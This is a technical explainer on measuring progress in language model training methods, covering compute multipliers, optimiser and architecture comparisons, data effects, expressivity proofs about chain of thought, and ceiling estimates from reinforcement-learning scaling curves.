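D is the number of training tokens, and the other three numbers on the right come from the fit. When a new method reached a loss L after D_new tokens, solving the equation for D_old gave the number of tokens the old method would need for the same loss. The multiplier is D_old / D_new. If the new method reaches a loss of 3.2 with 10 billion tokens and the old method's curve crosses 3.2 at 13 billion, the multiplier is 1.3. The token ratio equals the compute ratio here because the two models are the same size, provided both methods also use the same compute per token.

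Both methods must use the same test text and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can't be compared across tokenizers.

### What AdamW and Muon do with a gradient

Optimisers are a good worked example because researchers have proposed many and tested them unusually carefully. At each training step, the program calculates a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The simplest optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

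AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescales the gradient first. For each parameter w it keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v. The update is

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε) − ηλw.

Dividing by √v makes the steps about the same size for parameters with small, steady gradients as for those with large, steady ones. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and the last term is weight decay with strength λ.

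AdamW updates each parameter separately, while Muon updates a whole matrix at once. Most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices, which are tables that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M and puts M through five rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iteration. The output approximates a matrix that has the same directions as M but stretches all of them equally. Muon then subtracts η times this output from the parameters.

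A matrix of four parameters shows the difference. Suppose the gradients are 3 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row, and stay the same from step to step. This gradient matrix multiplies the input (1, 1) by 4 and the input (1, −1) by 2. AdamW divides each gradient by its own size, so all four entries become 1. The result multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the update omits the weaker direction. The exact form of Muon's operation gives the identity matrix, which multiplies both inputs by 1.

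Muon's extra matrix multiplications also add overhead. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a good implementation keeps it below 10% of each step. In a model trained with Muon, AdamW still updates some parameters, such as those that represent individual tokens.

### Ten optimisers against a tuned AdamW

Papers introducing optimisers have typically claimed that the new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives, including Muon, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter.

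The researchers spent most of their effort on tuning. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, then retuned the settings whose best value shifted with scale on six more. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best settings with a fitted formula. A full search for AdamW at that size reached a loss within 0.003 of the one the predicted settings gave.

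Fair tuning removed much of the claimed gain. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser could seem twice as fast as a badly tuned AdamW while being no better than a well-tuned one. Against the tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast. Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair, because the best settings differ. Lion, one of the ten, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

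The remaining gain shrank as the models grew. The best optimisers had multipliers of up to 1.4 at 130 million parameters, roughly 1.3 at the next two sizes, and only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. These multipliers measure savings in tokens, so if Muon uses 10% more compute per token, a multiplier of 1.1 saves no compute.

A multiplier of 1.1 is also close to the smallest the experiment could detect. By a rough estimate, using Chinchilla formula constants that come from different text, 10% more data lowers the loss by about 0.0075 for a model trained on 193 billion tokens, the largest amount in the study. That is only slightly more than the 0.0064 margin within which Wen and colleagues treat settings as near-optimal. The 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 193 billion tokens averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon.

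They also predict from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, nearly six times the size of their largest model. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model released in 2025, chose a variant of Muon, which is a reason to doubt the prediction, although their choice is not a controlled comparison. The finding that the gain shrinks between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters is much better supported.

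The amount of data per parameter also affects the result. Muon was the best optimiser at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimisers can cross while this happens, so Wen and colleagues compare only finished runs.

A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimisers Mars and AdEMAMix above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours optimisers that average the noise away. The best optimiser may therefore depend on how many chips a developer has, since large clusters need large batches to keep their chips busy.

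*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) gives further evidence on small models, with learning rates tuned for both optimisers at each model size and amount of data. For a model with 600 million parameters, the best rate was 0.0025 for AdamW and 0.014 for Muon, so using the same rate for both would have made the comparison unfair. At 60 million parameters, Muon's loss was lower by 0.03 to 0.20. The researchers did not tune one of Muon's settings separately in every case, but they measured the effect on loss as at most 0.016, and tuning it could only have increased Muon's lead. This agrees with Wen and colleagues that Muon has a real advantage in small models, but the difference in loss still has to be converted into a multiplier using AdamW's own curve.

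### An old architecture against a new one

Moving from LSTMs to transformers is a much larger change than switching to a new optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they put one older component back into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant.

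| Older component | Newer component | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers after each block of calculations | Rescaling them before it | 1.87 |
| SGD, an optimiser that does not rescale each gradient | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU, a function applied between matrix multiplications | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Older schedules for changing the learning rate | Cosine schedule | below 1.05 |

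The result for SGD depends heavily on tuning. SGD performed very poorly with batches above 128 text sequences, and Gundlach and colleagues got the gap down to 1.67 only by using smaller batches and settings recommended in a recent paper.

Multipliers from separate ablations can't be multiplied together to get the combined gain. When the researchers reversed four of the improvements at once, they measured a combined multiplier of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. They suggest that an old component performs worse among modern ones than in its original design, so each ablation overstates the gain. The measurement method may explain part of the discrepancy, because reading the multiplier from individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7.

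To compare architectures, they trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned each architecture the same amount. They searched for the best learning rate at four or more model sizes and fitted a trend to set the rate at the others. They counted operations with a profiler instead of using the 6ND approximation.

The decision not to use dropout in the LSTM shows how much a baseline can matter. Older recipes recommend dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit memorisation. It helps when a model sees a small dataset many times, but here the models had plenty of fresh text. Removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, with a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.067, that improvement is equivalent to using (4.6 / 4.0)^(1/0.067), or about eight, times as much compute.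 Following the old recipe would therefore have overstated the transformer's advantage about eightfold at that size, which is about as large as the entire advantage measured at a loss of 5.3, a factor of 7.9.

### From 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP

An earlier version of the study gave multipliers of 6.3 and 26 at the two losses for which the current version gives 7.9 and 29. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* places the earlier figures at 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the multiplier is a power of compute, its exponent is

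log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.417.

Each tenfold increase in compute then raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.417, or about 2.6. There are eight tenfold increases between 10^15 and 10^23 FLOP, so the extrapolated multiplier is 6.3 × 10^(8 × 0.417), or roughly 13,600.

Epoch AI reports a figure of over 20,000. The earlier version of the study gives 21,400 for the largest training runs of 2025, which it puts at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The two-point line gives about 18,000 at that amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues built their total from several parts, including their own estimates of 846 for the change from LSTMs to early transformers and nearly 10 for a better balance between parameters and data, and a factor of about 2 from the literature for another design change. The two calculations agree in order of magnitude, but they are not independent, because both extend the same small experiments.

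Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. The measured multipliers of 7.9 and 29 give a multiplier of about 9,000 at 10^23 FLOP. If each measurement were wrong by 20%, in opposite directions, the result could be anywhere from 1,800 to 98,000.

The LSTM curve requires much more extrapolation than the transformer curve. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. With a multiplier of 13,600, an LSTM would need about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^23, which is ten orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even the multiplier of 26 implies an LSTM run of about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, larger than any the researchers carried out, so this figure must also depend on the fitted curve. In that version, they fitted their curves only to runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's slope comes from less than one order of magnitude of compute.

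A multiplier also may not keep growing at the same rate. In an influential 2020 scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of a larger budget on parameters, and the Chinchilla study later corrected this balance between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the multiplier from that correction and found that it first shrinks towards one as compute grows, then rises again. Extrapolating from two budgets in the range where it shrinks would wrongly predict that the gain disappears.

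Older machine translation results offer a rough check at larger budgets. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) uses figures from the paper that introduced the transformer. One transformer, trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, matched or beat a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19, a factor of 23. A larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, performed about as well as a rival that took 1.2 × 10^21, a factor of 52. The two-point line predicts factors of about 180 and 410 at those budgets. Both are about eight times too high, after extrapolating only two or three orders of magnitude. The comparison is imperfect because the rivals were not plain LSTMs and the measure was translation quality.

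The experiments support the claim that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models got larger. The factor of 20,000 is an extrapolation of that growth, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Advances that depend on compute

Sanderson and colleagues propose sorting advances by comparing a new method with its predecessor at a baseline compute budget and at a higher one. They call an advance compute-independent if the gain is similar at both budgets, and compute-dependent if the gain is small or negative at the baseline but large at the higher budget.

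They tested this with nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, at two sizes. The compute-independent advances gave a combined multiplier of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. Their effect improved with size, as expected, but two sizes are too few to tell whether the trend continues. Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence for the compute-independent group. Over a range of sizes, their modern transformer and one with 2017-style components had nearly the same scaling exponent.

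Sanderson and colleagues also estimate multipliers from published results, and some of these figures mix throughput with compute efficiency. They list FlashAttention as a compute-independent advance, although it leaves the required computation unchanged. Their estimate of 4.8 for sparse attention multiplies a reduction in parameters by a reduction in time per step. They get a factor of 11 by comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which were trained on different chips.

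The same problem may explain part of a disagreement about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. Sanderson and colleagues put the multiplier at about 7, based on a reported training speedup. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 2 or less, and give more weight to studies that let each design use its best combination of size and data for a given number of FLOP. Their approach is closer to a matched-loss comparison, though they did not run the experiment. They also accept that newer methods for adding experts might give gains that grow with scale.

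A multiplier that depends on scale must be reported with both a compute budget and a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, only because the runs get larger, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at a constant factor of 2. The measured rate of progress also depends on the budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP doubles about every 13 months, compared with the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found for historical models of all sizes.

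### Better data counted as a better algorithm

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement and subtracting the part due to more compute. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* relays the objection that the remainder mostly reflects better training data. If a new model has both a new design and a cleaner dataset, comparing it with an old model can't show which of the two helped.

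To separate them, testers can train every design on every dataset. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did this with seven published training recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and seven public text datasets from 2019 to 2025, at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The researchers tuned learning rates at a few combinations of size and data. For their scaling curves, they repeated each run with at least three random starting points to estimate the noise. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave 3.7.

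Multiplying these two gains doesn't give the combined gain either. Their product is about 44, but when the researchers changed recipe and data together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. However, gains that add in test scores need not multiply in compute.

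The comparison used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because each collection of text has its own entropy and so losses can't be compared directly. The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than the web pages on a coding test.

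The small size of the models may also favour data over design. The researchers suggest that small models gain more from careful filtering because they can store less, and that some design changes help only in large runs, for instance by keeping training stable. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore good evidence that data can outweigh design in small runs, but weak evidence about the largest ones.

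### The teacher's compute

Distillation can make a model look as if it took far less compute to train than it did. DistilBERT is a small model that learned from the output of BERT, a language model from 2018. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of BERT's training compute, which suggests a multiplier of 33. But counting BERT's own training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, for slightly less ability.

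How much of the teacher's compute to count depends on why the teacher was trained and how many models learn from it. If a developer needs the large model anyway, only the small model's additional compute counts, and the factor of 33 is a fair estimate of the saving. If ten small models learn from one teacher built for the purpose, each uses 13% of BERT's compute, including its share of the teacher's, and the multiplier is about 7.7. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single small model, all of the teacher's compute counts.

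The same applies to synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. The new model's compute total should include the final training run, the compute used to generate the text, and a share of the compute used to train the model that generated it.

### A growing multiplier or a higher ceiling

A multiplier that grows with the compute budget can come from a better exponent or a higher ceiling, but only a higher ceiling allows results that the old method couldn't reach at any budget. In the invented example, the two differ little over a short range of budgets.

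One of its methods lowers the floor from 1.8 to 1.7. Suppose testers train models with this method at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP and, measuring without error, find multipliers of 2.25, 2.49 and 2.79. A method with the old floor and a slightly better exponent could give 2.25, 2.50 and 2.79. At the middle budget, the two methods differ in loss by about 0.0007. Wen and colleagues ignored changes smaller than 0.003 when they tuned their optimisers, so even their careful experiment would have missed this difference.

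The two explanations give different multipliers at larger budgets. At 10^28 FLOP, the multiplier is 6.6 if the exponent is better and 15 if the floor is lower.

Testing over a wider range of compute helps, but the benefit grows slowly. Even if the tests ran from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP, the difference in loss at the middle budget would be only about 0.006, roughly the margin within which Wen and colleagues call an optimiser's settings near-optimal. A slightly worse learning rate for one of the methods could hide the difference or create a false one.

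## How to prove that a method cannot do something at any compute

The strongest evidence for a ceiling gain is a proof that no model of the old type can do a task correctly for inputs of every length, together with a proof that some model of the new type can. The first proof applies to every setting of the parameters, so more training or better data can't overcome the limit. For most methods nobody has such a proof, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from training runs. The best-understood exception is the comparison between a transformer that answers immediately and one that first writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought.

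### Circuits and depth

The proofs compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes some bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation takes when hardware is unlimited.

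Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for each input length n. Three classes of problems matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits with majority gates can solve at a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of n, such as n².
- **NC1** has the same limit on size, but its gates take at most two inputs and its depth may grow in proportion to log n. Doubling the input then adds a constant number of levels.
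- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Most researchers believe that the three classes differ, but the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that even whether TC0 equals P is an open question.

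### Why fixed layers mean fixed depth

A transformer runs its layers in sequence but processes all the tokens within a layer in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a TC0 circuit can do everything such a model does before it outputs a token. They assume that the model has a fixed number of layers and that, for an input of n tokens, its numbers have a precision proportional to log n bits, which is enough to record a token's position.

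The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention is the hard part, because it averages up to n lists of numbers. Adding n numbers one at a time takes n steps, but a circuit of majority gates can add them at a depth that doesn't depend on n. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth.

Making the model wider doesn't remove this limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer stays in TC0 even if its width, the number of values it keeps for each token, grows as any fixed power of n. Padding the input with blank tokens doesn't help either. Both changes can add an enormous amount of compute, but all of it runs in parallel.

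### What written steps add

With a chain of thought, the model appends each token it writes to its input and runs again, so each pass through the layers can use the results of earlier passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that T written steps let a fixed-depth transformer simulate any circuit with T gates. Each step computes one gate. Attention retrieves the gate's two inputs from the text so far, the rest of the model combines them, and the model writes down the result. The circuit can have any depth, so the number of layers no longer limits the depth of the calculation.

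Li and colleagues show that a transformer stays in TC0 if the number of steps it writes is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Their argument is that a circuit can examine every possible chain in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. Suppose each written token is a 0 or a 1 and the input has 1,000 tokens. Ten written steps allow only 2^10 = 1,024 chains, which a circuit can handle, but a thousand steps allow 2^1000, which is far too many to examine. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what longer chains allow.

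| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most TC0 |
| Proportional to n | At least every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly P |

The results in the last two rows assume somewhat idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that gives equal weight to the top-scoring tokens and none to the others, and they change the usual rescaling of numbers between layers.

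The extra running time alone doesn't explain the gain. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, one for each token it would have needed to solve the problem. It did no better than when it answered directly. Dots give later steps no intermediate results to build on.

### Tracking swaps among five people

Suppose five people occupy five rooms, and a document lists who swaps with whom, one swap per line. The task is to work out where everyone ends up. Ana starts in room 1, Ben in room 2 and Cara in room 3. If Ana and Ben swap and then Ben and Cara swap, Ana ends up in room 2, Ben in room 3 and Cara in room 1. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, Ana ends up in room 3, Ben in room 1 and Cara in room 2.

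Because order matters, counting how often each pair swaps is not enough to recover the arrangement. Checking whether the total number of swaps is even is easier, because it needs only a count, which majority gates can compute at constant depth. With four people or fewer, a fixed series of such counts is enough to recover the whole arrangement. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduces a test called StateBench, proves that an idealised fixed-depth transformer can track any system whose state can be recovered this way. With five people, no such series of counts exists.

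The proof that fixed depth fails uses a theorem David Barrington published in 1986. For any problem in NC1, a constant-depth circuit can translate the input into a list of rearrangements of five objects that returns them to their starting order exactly when the answer is yes. Each rearrangement takes at most four swaps. If a fixed-depth transformer could track the objects' order through lists of every length without written steps, a TC0 circuit could too. Combining that circuit with the translation circuit would give a TC0 circuit for every problem in NC1, making the two classes equal. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer exists.

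The difficulty goes away if the model writes down the current arrangement after each swap. Each step then depends only on the last written arrangement and the new swap. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so each step is equivalent to looking up one of 1,200 entries in a table, no matter how many swaps came before.

The same limit applies to tasks people care about more. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) encodes rearrangements of five objects as sequences of chess moves. A fixed-depth transformer that could work out the board position from a list of moves of any length could therefore track the rearrangements too.

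### The conjecture and the arithmetic

If someone proved that TC0 equals NC1, this argument would fail. Li and colleagues also give a version that needs no conjecture. They assume that every value in the model has a fixed number of bits, as on real chips, and that the chip rounds after each addition. Such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that tracking five objects is outside AC0.

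This version gains its certainty by assuming a weaker model. With a fixed number of bits, attention can't average evenly over inputs of unlimited length, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, so the model can't even count once the input is long enough. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 limit to far higher precision than anyone uses, so more precise arithmetic is unlikely to get around this limit.

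### Longer inputs and deeper models

The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit. For any single length, a large enough transformer can track the swaps at once. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up. The model combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combines the pairs, halving the list each round. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds and 45 layers.

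By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 swaps, apparently because they leave out the rounding. Either way, an 80-layer model could in principle handle longer lists than most users will give it.

The ceiling for this task disappears if depth can grow with log n. A looped transformer can increase its depth without changing its parameters, by looping more times on longer inputs. So about log n extra rounds of layers achieve what log n written steps cannot. A round of layers passes on a long list of numbers for every token in the input, whereas a written step passes on a single token.

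If another standard conjecture holds, a model looped to a depth proportional to log n cannot solve some problems in P that a long enough chain of thought can solve, such as systems of linear equations.

For 1,000 swaps, a developer can use either a deeper model or a long chain of thought, so choosing between them is a question of compute efficiency. Chain of thought gives a ceiling gain only if the number of layers is fixed and the inputs keep getting longer. A developer who claims a ceiling gain should therefore state both conditions.

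### What training finds

The proofs show which calculations a model can represent with some setting of its parameters. They don't show that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers on 100 million lists of rearrangements of five objects. For each model size, they recorded the longest list, n, on which the best model reached 95% accuracy. In models of width 512 with 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers needed was

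layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8.

They also kept the depth at 6 layers and varied the width, w, from 128 to 1,024, which gave

n = 7.2 × log₂ w − 41.7.

By these fits, a model needs 16 layers at width 512 to process a list of 100 rearrangements, while a model with only 6 layers needs a width of about 840,000. The second width is only a rough illustration, since it extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested, but the pattern agrees with the theory that a little extra depth can replace a very large amount of width.

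Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the same kind of task with and without a chain of thought. Without one, accuracy was usually about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. A chain of thought also shows the model the correct intermediate arrangements during training. To control for this extra information, they trained some models to predict those arrangements without letting them read their own earlier predictions. These models still failed to solve the task well, while those with a chain of thought succeeded.

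A failure that looks like the predicted one can have another cause. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked a model with 27 billion parameters to combine just two rearrangements. It got 3 of 100 cases right when it answered at once and 96 when it wrote out steps. But a fixed-depth transformer can easily represent the combination of two rearrangements, so the theorem can't explain the 97 errors. They must come from what the model learned or how Lee prompted it, and Lee warns against using the theorem to explain errors on short inputs.

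Written steps don't guarantee success either. Lee also gave ten models five documents with 1,000 room swaps each and let them reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five, but four other models solved none. One of these four reached its output limit before answering. Even a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right.

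Sonnet's median chain was 3,092 tokens long for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap in both cases. This matches the theory's prediction that chain length grows in proportion to n, although five documents per length is a small sample.

An ordinary program can also do the serial part. When Lee asked models only to list the swaps and had a program apply them in order, the seven models that were tested at every length all solved every document. Sonnet's median time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10, partly because it could read different parts of the document at the same time. A proof about a model on its own therefore doesn't apply to the same model with access to a program.

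### Recurrent designs

A recurrent model carries a running state from one token to the next, so the number of consecutive calculations grows with the length of the text even if the model writes nothing. Whether this helps depends on which updates to that state the design allows. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) notes that Mamba and similar models are recurrent in form but have the same limits as fixed-depth transformers.

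Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, can perform the necessary updates. It keeps a table of numbers, called its state, and multiplies it by the matrix I − βkkᵀ for each token. Here I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a list of numbers that depends on the token, and β sets the strength of the change. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and the state has two entries, a and b, then β = 2 swaps them exactly, turning (a, b) into (b, a). With β = 1, both entries become their average, so the state no longer records which was which. Many versions of the design don't let β exceed 1.

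StateBench trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 changes to a set of variables, including swaps. The transformers didn't fully learn the swap task even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNet learned it whether β could go up to 1 or up to 2. The version with β up to 2 kept working on lists about ten times as long as those in training, while the version with β up to 1 got worse as soon as the lists were longer than those in training. In theory, some setting of the better version's parameters would work at every length, but training didn't find it.

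The transformers also failed on long lists in the easiest task, in which no variable changes its value. A fixed-depth transformer can represent that task for every length, so failure on long inputs does not by itself prove a capability ceiling.

The experiment also showed that an earlier impossibility proof was misleading. Researchers had proved that a class of recurrent models that includes Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 can't determine whether a count is even or odd, yet the trained models succeeded on tasks that involve similar repeating patterns. The proof relied on exact arithmetic, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction that determines whether a count is even or odd by exploiting rounding. Nobody has shown that the trained models use this construction, but it shows that the limit doesn't apply to every form of rounded arithmetic.

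A recurrent layer's state has a fixed size, so it can't store arbitrarily long texts word for word. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes hybrids that use attention to recall earlier text and recurrent layers to track changes. But a suitable design is not enough by itself. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with the more flexible Gated DeltaNet, performed no better than chance on StateBench's swap problems at any length. Its layers could represent a method for solving them, but training on general text evidently hadn't taught it one.

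### Checklist for a claim of provable impossibility

1. The claim defines the task and the class of models, including the number of layers, the precision of the arithmetic, and whether the model can read its own output or run a program.
2. It specifies which of these may grow with the input, and how fast.
3. The proof covers every setting of the parameters. If researchers merely failed to train a good model, they have learned something about training, and the ceiling may be higher.
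4. Any unproved conjecture is stated, along with what would remain of the result if the conjecture were false.
5. The arithmetic in the proof is close enough to that of real chips that rounding can't reverse the conclusion.
6. Someone has worked out the cheapest way for the old method to handle the input lengths that users need. If a few more layers would be enough, the practical gain is in compute efficiency.
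7. For a ceiling gain, a second proof shows that the new method can do the task under comparable assumptions.
8. Experiments on trained models agree with the theory. The old method's limit should shift as predicted when testers change the depth or width, and the new method should keep working on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

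## How to estimate a method's ceiling from training runs

When there is no proof of impossibility, researchers estimate a method's ceiling by extrapolation. They train for a while, fit a curve that levels off, and take the level it approaches as their estimate of the ceiling. They then train longer to check whether the new results fall on the curve. This is weaker evidence than a proof, but it works for ordinary training recipes, which the proofs rarely cover.

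### A curve for reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to compare methods of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The researchers mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The score, R, is the average success rate.

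They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours. R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With B = 1.92, the value for the paper's standard recipe, the model has made 79% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

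To find the three numbers, Khatri and colleagues tried many combinations of A and C_mid, calculated the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score climbs quickly and doesn't follow the curve. When they trained the same recipe three times, the fitted A varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treat differences in A below 0.02 as noise.

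Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so their efficiency results include throughput gains. In the usual setup, the chips that write answers and the chips that update the model take turns. PipelineRL keeps both groups busy, and in their experiments it approached the ceiling much faster, partly because the chips were idle less and partly because the model learned from fresher answers. The ceiling, A, is less sensitive to the unit of compute. If every run became twice as fast, C_mid would halve and A would stay the same.

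### The check at 100,000 GPU-hours

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the curve to the first 50,000, excluding the start, gave a ceiling of A = 0.645, with B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The second half of the run followed the forecast closely, and a fit to the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655, within the margin of error.

A power law, the type of curve that describes loss in ordinary training, failed this check. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same data, starting at 1,500 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The two formulas are nearly the same when C is much larger than C_mid, and the power law gave the right ceiling only when the researchers fitted it to late data alone, such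 as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

The check is less demanding than it sounds because, according to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and reached 98% by 100,000. The forecast for the second half was a rise of at most 0.03. Similar checks on shorter runs and on a larger model also started at about 90% of the gain, by their fitted curves. The checks are good evidence that the score levels off where the sigmoid predicts, but they don't show that the steep part of the curve is enough to forecast the ceiling.

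### Which choices moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then varied its scale. The table gives four of the fitted curves.

| Run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
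| A larger mixture-of-experts model, Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling but made training approach it more slowly. The larger model raised the ceiling most and passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The training rule also affected the ceiling in early tests. Under DAPO, a common rule, the model stops learning from a token once the token's probability has moved too far since the model wrote the answer. CISPO limits how much such a token counts, but the model keeps learning from it. Replacing DAPO with CISPO in a simple baseline raised the ceiling by a wide margin. Loosening DAPO's cut-off first raised the ceiling and then lowered it.

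Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. They included how to average the training signal over answers, how to rescale the rewards, and whether to penalise long answers.

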